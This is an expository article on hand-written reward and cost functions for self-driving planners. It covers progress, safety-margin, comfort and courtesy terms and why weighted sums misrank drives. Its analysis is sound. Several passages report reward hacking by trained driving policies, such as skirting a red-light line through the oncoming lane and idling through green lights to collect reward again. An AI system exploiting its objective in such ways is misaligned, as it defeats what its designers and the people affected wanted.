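# Hand-Written Driving Rewards and Human Preferences: Why Weighted Sums of Progress, Safety Margin, Comfort and Courtesy Go Wrong

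## What a driving reward is and why engineers write one by hand

A driving reward is a formula that scores each moment of a self-driving car's behaviour, with higher scores for better driving. The planner is the part of the car that uses this score. In the usual arrangement, as Zhu and Zhao (2021) describe it in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, perception software turns sensor readings into a picture of the road and its users, the planner decides what to do, and control software turns the decision into steering, throttle and braking. The planner chooses a trajectory, which is the car's path over time, including its speed at each moment. Speed is included because a left turn at walking pace and one at 40 km/h can follow the same line on the road but are very different manoeuvres.

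The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. Time runs in short steps, say a tenth of a second each. At every step the car is in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The sum over the whole drive is the return, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write as

G(τ) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

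where τ (tau) is the trajectory, R₁ is the reward at the first step and R_T the reward at the last. Training searches for the policy, meaning the rule that leads from situations to actions, with the highest average return. Many algorithms also shrink rewards that lie further in the future. Knox and colleagues treat that as an aid to training and take the plain sum as the proper score for a drive that has an end.

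Engineers who build planners without such training usually write a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and the planner keeps it as low as it can. The planner in *Mosaic* (2026), for instance, picks among candidate trajectories by a hand-written score, and its cost is minus that score. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) gives a typical account of how such a planner works. At each planning step, it generates many random variations on its current plan, simulates where each would take the car and adds up the cost of each. It then averages the variations, with exponentially more weight on the lower-cost ones, carries out only the first action of the result and starts again.

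This kind of planner computes its cost while driving, whereas a trained policy uses its reward only during training, but in both cases the formula determines which drive counts as best. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) therefore hold, in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, that the faults they find in rewards also apply to the objective functions of conventional planners.

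### The standard formula

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums. In a form that covers the usual concerns, the reward at each step is

reward = (progress weight × progress) − (margin weight × shortfall in safety margin) − (comfort weight × squared jerk) − (courtesy weight × inconvenience to others)

Progress is distance gained along the route. The safety margin is the distance or time between the car and anything it could hit, and the shortfall is how far that margin falls below a chosen minimum. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch. Measuring inconvenience to others requires a comparison case.

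Suppose a reward adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 10 for each second of missing safety margin, 0.1 for each unit of squared jerk and 2 for each second of delay to another driver. A car that gains one metre in a step, with its margin half a second short, a jerk of 2 m/s³ and nobody delayed, scores 1 − 5 − 0.4 − 0 = −4.4. With the full margin, the same step would score 0.6.

The first three terms are common in the literature, but courtesy is much rarer. Zhu and Zhao found that driving studies usually write the reward as a linear combination of factors, and their table of reward terms lists jerk for comfort. The closest term to courtesy in that table is a penalty for blocking vehicles that have the right of way, and they list only one study that used it. The formula above also has no separate term for a crash, so a crash would count only as the largest possible shortfall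 in safety margin. Many published rewards add a collision penalty for that reason, and Abouelazm and colleagues put traffic rules in a separate category.

Formulas used in practice tend to gain terms. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) minimises an objective with eight terms, including progress, closeness to other road users, speed and smoothness of control.

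### Why write it by hand

One advantage of writing a reward by hand is that anyone can read it and argue with it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the complete reward used to train simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. At the settings used for testing, a car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, and waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. Hitting another vehicle subtracts 1 + 0.1v points, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. A collision at 10 m/s therefore subtracts 2 points, which is the reward for eight waypoints, or roughly forty seconds of driving. The car also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, because the collision ends the run. A reader may well think this penalty is too small, and can reach that view without training a car.

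Hand-written weights are also easy to change. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe the effect of each weight in plain language. For example, a higher penalty on acceleration and braking makes the car smoother but less reactive. A language model then turns a passenger's remark, such as "I am feeling dizzy", into new weights, which take effect once the passenger has approved a description of the change. Choosing good values is harder. Engineers typically tune the weights offline by trial and error, and Abouelazm and colleagues note that there is no intuitive guideline for balancing them. The exact values may matter less than one would expect. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a weight of 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, other combinations of weights changed its performance only slightly, while removing whole terms hurt it noticeably.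 However, people's preferences could be more sensitive to the weights than benchmark scores are.

A sum of small terms also gives the learner feedback at every step. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, and a learner that gets no feedback until the end can hardly tell which of several thousand actions helped. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) recount that early driving systems trained on very simple rewards, such as forward speed with the run ending at any infraction, and that these worked only on roads without other traffic. Designers then added terms for position, orientation and comfort. Jaeger and colleagues think this practice has gone too far, but they grant that dense feedback makes learning easier.

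The obvious alternative to writing a reward by hand is imitation learning, which trains a policy to match the actions that human drivers took in recorded situations. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes it as reproducing an expert's actions instead of formulating an explicit reward, though one branch of the field tries to infer the reward behind those actions. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) points out that this creates a mismatch, because training minimises the difference from the recorded action, while success on the road depends on the return over the whole drive, under a reward that the learner does not observe.

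Because of this mismatch, small errors carry the car into situations that the recordings do not cover. *SAFER* (2026) points out that demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections. *DriveDPO* (2025) reports that imitation often produces trajectories that look human but may be unsafe. For example, a left turn that starts half a second later than the recorded one is a close copy by most measures of distance, but it may put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

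Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that an explicit objective helps here. They kept a planner trained on recorded driving unchanged and added an eight-term objective, a check on predicted clearance and an extra braking rule on top of it. Over 220 simulated routes, collision events fell from 117 to 97, which is still many, and average route completion rose from about 56% to 72%. They tested the three additions together, so the objective's share of the improvement is unclear.

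### Wrong reward, weak optimiser, wrong forecast

A reward is misspecified when it ranks some drives differently from the people it should serve. Knox and colleagues require G(B) to be greater than G(A) exactly when people prefer drive B to drive A. A single pair of drives that breaks this rule proves the reward is flawed, but does not show how serious the flaw is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still lists rankings that conflict with human judgement among the difficulties of designing rewards by hand. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats such conflicts as a recurring failure, alongside redundant terms and reward hacking, in which software raises its score in a way the designer never intended.

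A formula that looks sensible can fail in use because, as Goodhart's law states, a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to raise it. The simulator used for the cars in Tartu represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car that crosses the line loses reward. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies. In about 16% of them, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, gone round the end of the line and lost no reward. (Most of the others arose because the test simulator defined a violation differently.) Designers who expect such loopholes add terms to block them. The objective of Hu and colleagues penalises both large sideways excursions and driving much faster than the original plan, to stop the optimiser from gaining progress in those ways.

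Bad driving can also come from a planner that optimises badly. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on an older reward with many added terms and measured them by a driving score that combines route completion with infractions. With the same reward, the average score was 34 when the algorithm learned from batches of 256 samples and 2 when the batches held 1,024. With the larger batches, training settled on a policy that hardly drove at all on many routes, which scored well on the reward's terms for position and orientation but poorly on speed.

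The two faults can occur together. That same reward also rewarded the car at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green so they could earn the reward again on the next red. Many training runs later abandoned this habit, so their optimiser had been stuck only for a time, but the trained cars still slowed down as they approached green lights. One can tell which fault is present by comparing the return of the bad drive with that of the drive people would have wanted. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward is wrong; if it scores lower, the optimiser failed to find something better.

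A planner with a sound reward and a good optimiser can still go wrong if it misjudges what other drivers will do. The safety margin in the formula depends on a forecast of where the other cars will be. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a case from June 2022. One of the company's driverless cars was turning left across traffic when a car approached in a lane reserved for right turns and buses, at about 40 mph where the limit was 25. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other driver went straight on and struck the rear of the stopped car. If the forecast had been correct, most people would have wanted the car to stop. The account is the company's own, but its remedy, an update to improve prediction, fits that explanation. Cruise counted one such incident in more than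 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

Hu and colleagues check each plan against only the most probable movement of each of the other road users. When they were more cautious and required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 0.1, the share of test situations with no acceptable plan rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

A richer reward doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares planners trained on a simple reward (reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road) with planners whose reward also covered comfort and lane alignment. Both kinds rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but neither maintained that low collision rate in traffic that followed a different driving model.

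### A left turn and the people in it

A car is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. It carries a passenger, another driver is approaching from the opposite direction, and more drivers are queued behind. Section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code requires the turning driver to yield to every approaching vehicle close enough to be a hazard at any time during the turn. Once the driver has yielded and signalled, drivers still approaching must yield to the turning car.

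| Person | Wishes the formula counts | Wishes it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | To arrive, without a crash and without lurching | To feel sure that the car has noticed the oncoming traffic |
| Oncoming driver | A safe gap, and no need to brake | To know early whether the car will go; the right of way as such |
| Drivers behind | Less waiting, if the courtesy term includes them | To see a turn, once begun, completed without a stop halfway |

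The passenger's unease is easy to overlook because the measurements may not show it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The drive turns out to be safe, but for a moment the passenger cannot tell whether the driver has seen the need to slow down. The oncoming driver, too, needs to know what the car is about to do. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, but none of the four terms measures predictability. The formula also handles right of way poorly, because the law gives the oncoming driver precedence and the formula measures only degrees of inconvenience.

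The list of interested parties could also include pedestrians, nearby residents, regulators and the companies that run the cars, as it does for Knox and colleagues, who expect the proper weight of each to vary by region. Leaving a wish out of the formula gives it zero weight. Suppose the car edges forward while it waits. It gains a metre of progress, keeps its full safety margin and produces almost no jerk, but the oncoming driver, unsure whether it is about to go, eases off the accelerator. Unless the courtesy term penalises that small loss of speed heavily enough, the formula ranks edging forward above standing still. The passenger might disagree with that ranking, though the drivers behind might welcome it.

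## Measuring progress, safety margin and comfort

To weigh progress against safety margin and comfort, an engineer first has to express each as a number that software can calculate at every step. Each term has several common formulas, which often rank the same two drives differently. The choice of formula therefore determines some rankings before anyone has chosen a weight.

### Progress

The most natural measure is the share of the route that the car completes in a step:

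progress = (route remaining before the step − route remaining after it) / length of the whole route

These shares add up to 1 over a completed trip. Knox and colleagues call this formula the obvious candidate but give a counterexample. One ride service always stops halfway to the destination. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Over ten trips the first earns 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second earns 5 × 1 = 5, so the formula scores them equally. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, and most passengers would surely agree.

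The formula gives every metre the same value, but the value of a trip to a passenger depends on where it ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that this value is usually lowest at a point far from both the start and the destination. The value also depends on the errand: if the car stops short of a pharmacy, a passenger who urgently needs medicine loses far more than one who wanted a snack. The car will rarely have information about the errand, though passengers could choose to indicate that arriving matters a great deal.

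A reward for arrival alone scores the two services correctly, with 0 points for the first and 5 for the second. But it gives a car that stops 50 metres from the door the same score as one that never left, and it gives a learner almost no feedback along the way. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues lists several rewards for reaching the goal, one of which adds bonuses at 40% and 60% of the route. Many designers instead reward the distance covered or the speed in each step.

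Rewarding a car for its speed at each time step amounts to rewarding it for distance, because speed multiplied by the length of the step is the distance covered. A car that covers a kilometre at 2 m/s therefore receives the same total reward as one that covers it at 10 m/s. Passengers care how long a trip takes, so designers often subtract a penalty for each step. A 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues, which Knox and colleagues reproduce, gives 1 point for getting across an intersection with a blocked view, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. With these values, the penalty for waiting 20 seconds cancels the reward for crossing.

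Penalizing a car for every second that passes can make a crash score better than a long wait. In the 2024 review's example, a stationary obstacle blocks the lane. A human driver would wait as long as it took, but a car that loses points every second may eventually lose fewer by driving into the obstacle. At the rates Isele and colleagues chose, 200 seconds of waiting carried the same penalty as a collision. Their training runs lasted at most 60 seconds, so the problem would not have shown up there. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) ends a run without a penalty when time runs out, because a car at an intersection may have good reason to wait. However, its reward includes a term for keeping to a desired speed, so standing still still lowers the car's score.

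Other progress formulas have simpler flaws. Rewarding speed or distance travelled also rewards a car for driving away from its destination. Using straight-line distance to the goal fixes that but misleads where the road bends, so the 2024 review recommends distance along the route. It also criticises fixed target speeds, which designers usually take from the speed limit regardless of traffic or weather. A car that sensibly slows down in fog then loses points. A 2019 reward by Chen and colleagues, which Knox and colleagues also reproduce, equals the smaller of the car's speed and 10 minus that speed, in metres per second. It is highest at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h, on every road.

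### Safety margin

Engineers measure the margin to another vehicle mainly by distance, headway and time to collision. Headway is the distance divided by the following car's speed, and time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travels at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, its headway is 30 / 15 = 2 seconds and its time to collision is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds.

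Rewarding distance directly is the crudest option. A 2020 reward by Wang and colleagues gives 0.02 points per metre of distance ahead or behind, up to 20 metres, and 0.1 per metre to the side, up to 3.5 metres. Under this formula, widening a gap from 1 metre to 2 is worth exactly as much as widening it from 18 to 19, a difference that most passengers would not notice. A penalty that starts only below a threshold avoids this:

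penalty = f(time to collision) if the time to collision is below the threshold, otherwise 0

Here f is either a constant or, more realistically, 1 divided by the time to collision. If f is the latter and the threshold is 3 seconds, the penalty is 0.5 at 2 seconds, 1 at 1 second and 2 at half a second. At 3.1 seconds the penalty is already zero, so leaving more room doesn't improve the planner's score.

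The 2024 review argues for time to collision over distance and headway because a short time to collision nearly always calls for an immediate response, while a short gap may be harmless. But short gaps do seem to bother passengers. In the online questionnaire reported in *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun*, the most common reasons people gave for feeling uncomfortable beside a driver were close following and fast driving. A car that follows 10 metres behind another on a motorway, both at 30 m/s, is doing both, but the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the penalty is zero. The passenger's discomfort is still reasonable, because if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind does not react at once, the time to collision drops to 0.75 seconds within one second.

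The same finding is relevant to whether the reward should include a safety margin at all. Knox and colleagues classify a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as a hint about how to drive, and they advise designers to reward outcomes such as not crashing. That advice is sound if the margin matters only because it prevents crashes. But for a passenger who dislikes sitting close behind a lorry, the closeness is itself a bad outcome, even if the drive ends safely.

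A fixed collision penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for a crash at full speed, so some designers multiply it by the square of the speed plus a constant. But a collision penalty alone gives a near miss the same score as a comfortable pass, so the 2024 review recommends both a collision penalty and a continuous term for risk.

### A risk term based on worst cases

The 2024 review found no reinforcement-learning reward that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework for calculating how much clearance two road users need if things go as badly as its assumptions allow. In 2025 Abouelazm and colleagues built one. At its centre is a penalty that depends on the distance to another vehicle both lengthwise and sideways:

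penalty = [ ((|dx| − cx) / rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy) / ry)^Py + 1 ]^(−P)

The distances dx and dy run between the centres of the two vehicles. Half their combined length is cx and half their combined width is cy, so |dx| − cx is the free space between bumpers. The clearances the designers want are rx and ry. The exponents Px and Py set how much each direction matters. The lengthwise exponent is larger when one car follows another, and the sideways exponent is larger for oncoming traffic and stationary obstacles. Points with the same penalty form an oval around the other vehicle, so the formula is called an ellipse function.

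With the published settings for following (Px = 4, P = 4), the penalty is 1 when the bumpers touch, about 0.78 at half the desired clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and less than 0.001 at one and a half times the clearance. These values treat the sideways gap as zero when one car is directly behind the other. The printed formula does not set zero as the minimum gap, and for two cars 1.8 metres wide it would give almost no penalty in that position, so the software presumably does set that minimum.

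Abouelazm and colleagues calculate this penalty twice. The first version uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. In the second, the clearance depends on how fast the vehicles are moving, and this is where Responsibility-Sensitive Safety comes in. For a car that follows another,

desired gap = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

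The calculation assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², while the car behind accelerates at 6 m/s² for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If both start at 6 m/s, the car behind travels 2.1 metres during the reaction time and 7.6 metres while braking, and the car in front takes 2.3 metres to stop, so the desired gap is 2.1 + 7.6 − 2.3 = 7.4 metres. A stationary obstacle has no braking distance to subtract, so the gap becomes 9.7 metres. For two cars approaching head-on, the gap is the sum of both cars' stopping distances, about 19 metres.

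For vehicles whose paths cross, the second version uses time to collision instead. The method draws a circle around each vehicle, assumes that they accelerate towards each other as hard as possible and solves for the moment when the circles touch. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that time divided by 7 seconds, limited to between 0 and 1, so it is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. The final risk term is the average of the two versions for whichever road user poses the highest risk at that moment.

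The researchers trained simulated cars at seven intersections without traffic lights and tested them at three others. They compared the full reward with the same reward minus the risk term, at three levels of traffic.

| Share of the maximum traffic | Collisions, without and with the risk term | Left the road, without and with | Reached the goal, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% and 19.6% | 0.2% and 7.3% | 64.0% and 73.1% |
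| 75% | 53.9% and 30.5% | 0.1% and 8.9% | 45.5% and 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7% and 38.8% | 0.0% and 12.8% | 36.3% and 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. This is a fall in percentage points, from 50.7% to 29.6%, so the average collision rate fell by about two fifths. In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 24 points but road departures rose by 13, which offsets about half of the improvement. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a distance and finishing the task, but it could also mean that the penalty for closeness pushes cars off the road.

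The baselines were reduced versions of the researchers' own reward, so the test does not show how the risk term compares with a simple threshold on time to collision. It also does not isolate the contribution of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, because the formula omits that model's clearances for crossing traffic, the main danger at an intersection. The cars drove at no more than 6 m/s, and even with the risk term they crashed in almost two in five runs in the densest traffic. The researchers did not ask passengers or other drivers what they thought of the driving.

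### Comfort

Comfort terms nearly always measure motion, and the standard one adds up squared jerk over time. A jerk of 4 m/s³ for one second therefore gets the same penalty as a jerk of 1 m/s³ for sixteen seconds (4² × 1 = 1² × 16 = 16).

These are very different rides. In the first, the car goes from coasting to braking at 4 m/s² within a second. In the second, the car has to surge gently, speeding up and slowing down every two seconds, and its acceleration never exceeds 0.5 m/s². The acceleration could not keep rising throughout the ride, because after sixteen seconds it would reach 16 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

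Other formulas break the tie, but in opposite directions. *Comparative Study of Cooperative Platoon Merging Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* uses unsquared jerk, either averaged over a group of vehicles or taken as the largest value among them. Summed over time for a single car, unsquared jerk is 4 for the hard brake and 16 for the surging, so the hard brake looks better. If a formula counts only the highest jerk of the drive, the hard brake gets 4 and the surging gets 1, so the surging looks better. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a jerk limit of 0.9 m/s³, taken from earlier research, and both rides exceed it.

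Passengers would probably find the comparison easy. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) seated 23 people in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and had them rate 136 short pushes in different directions. Discomfort rose roughly in line with peak acceleration. For forward pushes, a typical participant rated peaks of up to 0.28 m/s² as excellent, up to 0.89 as good, up to 1.23 as so-so and above 2.12 as terrible. For sideways pushes, each of these thresholds was 0.25 m/s² lower. On that scale the hard brake is terrible and each surge is about very good, although sixteen seconds of surging might bother someone who gets carsick.

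More surprisingly, pushes with higher jerk felt slightly more comfortable on average. They were also shorter, and some participants said that the briefest ones were over before they could become unpleasant. Others found a sharper kick worse. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 of the 23 people and increased it for 6. De Winkel and colleagues did not test very abrupt braking and do not rule out that it makes discomfort worse. But their data suggest that a comfort term with jerk alone omits acceleration, the more important quantity. The reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises both.

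Studies on real roads and test tracks complicate the picture. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, cite earlier work in which jerk affected comfort even more than acceleration did. They drove 36 people round a test track in an automated car that braked in three ways:

| Braking style | Peak braking | Jerk as braking builds up | Summed squared jerk during build-up |
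|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.0 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ | 0.60 |
| Two steps, gentle | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.3 m/s³ | 0.65 |
| Two steps, firm | 1.5 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.6 m/s³ | 1.10 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Passengers rated all three styles above 6 out of 7 on average, even though two of them exceed the limit of 0.9 m/s³. When they ranked the styles, the gentle two-step version, modelled on a professional chauffeur, came first most often, though only its lead over the firm version was statistically significant. Squared jerk would have put the one-step version narrowly first and the firm version clearly last, so it agrees fairly well with the passengers in this experiment. However, all three styles were mild, and the formula is more likely to go wrong when it compares a short, strong jerk with a long, weak one.

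People also accept harder braking when they can see a reason for it. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) tested 41 passengers in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for crosswalks and blind intersections. Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, but they accepted 3.5 m/s² when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly. Even the middle rate is above the level that people in the simulator called terrible. The results may differ partly because the people in the simulator had their eyes closed, and they told the researchers that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable. A threshold from one of these studies would therefore be poor at predicting comfort in the other.

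*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* found that sideways and rotational motion affected comfort more than forward motion did, which agrees with the simulator results. Many comfort terms measure only forward jerk, so they miss much of what a passenger feels in a turn.

The scale of the comfort term can also make it almost irrelevant. In their 2025 reward, Abouelazm and colleagues divide jerk by the largest value the car could produce, which is its maximum acceleration of 8 m/s² divided by the length of a time step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, that maximum is 80 m/s³, and the hard brake described above, at 4 m/s³, is only 5% of it. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) avoids the question of scale by taking comfort out of the sum and restricting the planner to actions within set limits on acceleration, braking and jerk. Some benchmarks use similar limits as a pass-or-fail test.

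### Braking late but safely

A comfort term based on motion does not measure a passenger's fear during late braking. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 40 km/h and will brake at 2.5 m/s², which takes about 25 metres. It stops with 10 metres to spare if it starts braking 35 metres from the queue, and with 2 metres to spare if it starts 27 metres away. The braking and jerk are the same in both cases. The only difference is that in the second case the passenger watches the queue approach at a constant speed for another 0.7 seconds, during which acceleration and jerk are both zero.

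The safety term may not register it either. In the second case the time to collision never falls below about 1.3 seconds, so a threshold of 1 second produces no penalty. The lowest value also comes at the wrong moment, when the car has slowed to about 11 km/h and the passenger already knows it will stop.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, provide unusually direct evidence that passengers react to more than motion. They recorded a real car as it took a bend and stopped at a stop sign, once calmly and once more dynamically, and replayed the motion to 32 people in a moving simulator. In some runs a pedestrian crossed at the sign. The car's movements were the same with and without the pedestrian, apart from a longer wait at the sign, and participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable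 they felt.

With the calm style, the pedestrian made no significant difference to the loss of comfort, and some participants said that seeing the car brake in good time increased their trust. With the dynamic style, the pedestrian doubled the loss of comfort. A jerk term would give the same penalty with or without the pedestrian, and so would a safety margin measured to the stop sign. Van Elburg and colleagues explain the difference by what would have happened if the braking had failed. One participant felt that a run was more aggressive than an earlier one, and was surprised to learn that the two were the same.

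Passengers can find braking too early as well as too late. In the track test by Horn and colleagues, passengers more often described the firm two-step braking as too late. But in an earlier study the paper cites, passengers judged a very gradual style to be too early and less pleasant than a later, firmer one. The right moment to brake seems to depend on when the passenger expects the car to react, which neither acceleration nor distance measures.

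Measuring the fear itself is also difficult. Van Elburg and colleagues used software to analyse video of 24 participants' faces during the most uncomfortable run. For 15 of them, it detected only a neutral expression throughout. Among the other nine, the most common expression was happiness. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was a better measure, but it also responds to other kinds of arousal. For now, a designer who wants to include this fear has to ask passengers about it.

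### Missing and double-counted terms

Nine of the publications covered in the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues have no comfort term. Only one counts headway towards comfort, and the review found no reward that covered fuel or other running costs. Knox and colleagues point out that without a comfort term, a car that earns points for progress may learn to accelerate and brake hard.

Adding terms creates the opposite risk, that two of them measure the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty, which both count damage to the car in a crash. Both penalties are still needed, because only the collision penalty covers injuries to people and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. They solve this by separating harm to people, damage to other objects and repairs to the car itself, and counting each once.

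Comfort and safety are harder to separate. Penalties for hard braking, which two publications in the 2024 review use, protect the passenger from a jolt but also discourage braking when it is needed to avoid a crash. Close following is both dangerous and unpleasant. In 2025 Abouelazm and colleagues deliberately left headway out of their comfort term because their risk term already covered it. That avoids counting headway twice, but it assumes that a formula based on braking distances also describes what frightens passengers, which the experiment with the pedestrian gives reason to doubt.

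Progress and speed also overlap in their reward. One term rewards the distance covered in each step, and a smaller one penalises any departure from a desired speed of 4 m/s. In a single step on an empty road, the car gets a higher reward at its top speed of 6 m/s than at 4 m/s, because the extra distance outweighs the penalty. Over a whole route, the distance is the same at either speed, so 4 m/s scores higher because it avoids the penalty. The speed the car learns to drive at therefore depends on how strongly the training algorithm discounts later rewards, which is unrelated to how fast anyone wants to travel.

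## Adding the terms up: what fixed weights can and cannot express

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one thing the planner will give up to get more of another. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 3 points for each metre by which the car passes too close to a cyclist. The planner will then accept up to three seconds of delay to gain a metre of clearance. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate. Only these ratios affect how the reward ranks drives, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* points out. A reward with four terms thus has three independent exchange rates.

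Real planners have many more weights. *PlannerForge* (2026), a system for testing and adjusting planners, works with one called Frenetix that has thirteen named weights, and hence twelve exchange rates. It offers presets with names such as Comfort, Sporty and Safety. Someone who picks Sporty sets all twelve rates at once, but can't tell from the name how much clearance the car will give up to save a second.

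### Why the rates are hard to choose

The terms come in different units, often with no obvious conversion between them. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking the law, which may bring fines, hours with police and courts, and perhaps time in prison. They suspect that designers rely on trial and error partly because they lack a principled way to compare units. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that such weights may suit only the training algorithm and the situations in which the team tested them.

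The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much its term matters. Hu and colleagues use weights from 0.05 to 25 in their objective, and they caution against comparing them directly because the terms have different scales. In *Driving is a Game*, comfort counts for almost as much as the whole range of forward movement, even though progress has a weight of 0.9 and comfort only 0.15. The comfort term is either 0 or 1, while the progress term is forward movement, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.19. Going from no forward movement to the maximum therefore adds 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.17 points, and going from an uncomfortable plan to a comfortable one adds 0.15. The same planner gives a penalty of 1.5 for colliding with another vehicle and the same penalty for coming too close to one, so it treats a near miss and a crash as equally bad.

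An exchange rate can depend on time without the designer noticing. Suppose the 3-point penalty for each missing metre applies every second the car is too close. A car that is one metre too close for four seconds loses 12 points. If it passes the cyclist twice as fast, it is too close for only two seconds and loses 6. A fast pass therefore scores better than an equally close slow one, which is the opposite of what the cyclist would want.

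### A compromise that no weights select

Some choices are out of reach however carefully an engineer sets the weights. Take the car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and score its options from 0 to 1 on progress and on safety margin. It can force its way through, which scores (1, 0). It can creep forward and wait for a gap, which scores (0.4, 0.4), or it can stay at the line, which scores (0, 1). If progress has weight w and margin has weight 1 − w, then

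score = w × progress + (1 − w) × margin

| Option | Progress | Margin | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force through | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Creep and wait | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stay at the line | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Creeping scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 for any w. Forcing through scores w and staying scores 1 − w, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more. Creeping therefore never gets the highest score, although many human drivers would choose it.

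No option in the table beats another on both progress and margin. Options that no other option beats in this way are called Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front. On a graph of progress against margin, creeping lies on the inner side of the straight line between the two extremes, so a weighted sum can't select it. Robotics researchers have documented the same problem. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) shows an indoor robot whose planner cannot find the path between the obstacles, whatever the weights. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) describes another case in which no tuning produces the intermediate trade-off.

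People would presumably prefer a car that creeps at every turn to one that forces its way through fifty turns in a hundred and stays at the line for the other fifty, because the second car would have no safety margin at all in fifty of its turns. A defender of the weighted sum could argue that creeping still deserves to lose, since it scores 0.4 on both measures and the second car averages 0.5 on both. That would follow if people cared only about the averages. But the first part of the safety margin is worth more to them than the last part, and a score that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 cannot reflect that.

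So the fault may lie in the scores that go into the sum. Taking the square root of each score leaves the extremes unchanged, since √0 = 0 and √1 = 1, but raises creeping to √0.4 ≈ 0.63 on both counts. Creeping now beats the extremes by 0.63 to 0.5 at equal weights, and it wins for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* defends linear rewards in this way. Following a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, it keeps the sum linear and puts any curvature into the features, the measured quantities that the weights multiply. This keeps the sum easy to read and makes it much easier to fit to people's choices.

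This reply is correct, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of features. The square root works in the example because the desired answer was known in advance. (Raising each score to any positive power below about 0.76 would also make creeping win at equal weights.) In the extreme case, an engineer could give a weight of 1 to a single feature called "how good people think this drive is", which would make the reward linear and perfect but impossible to compute.

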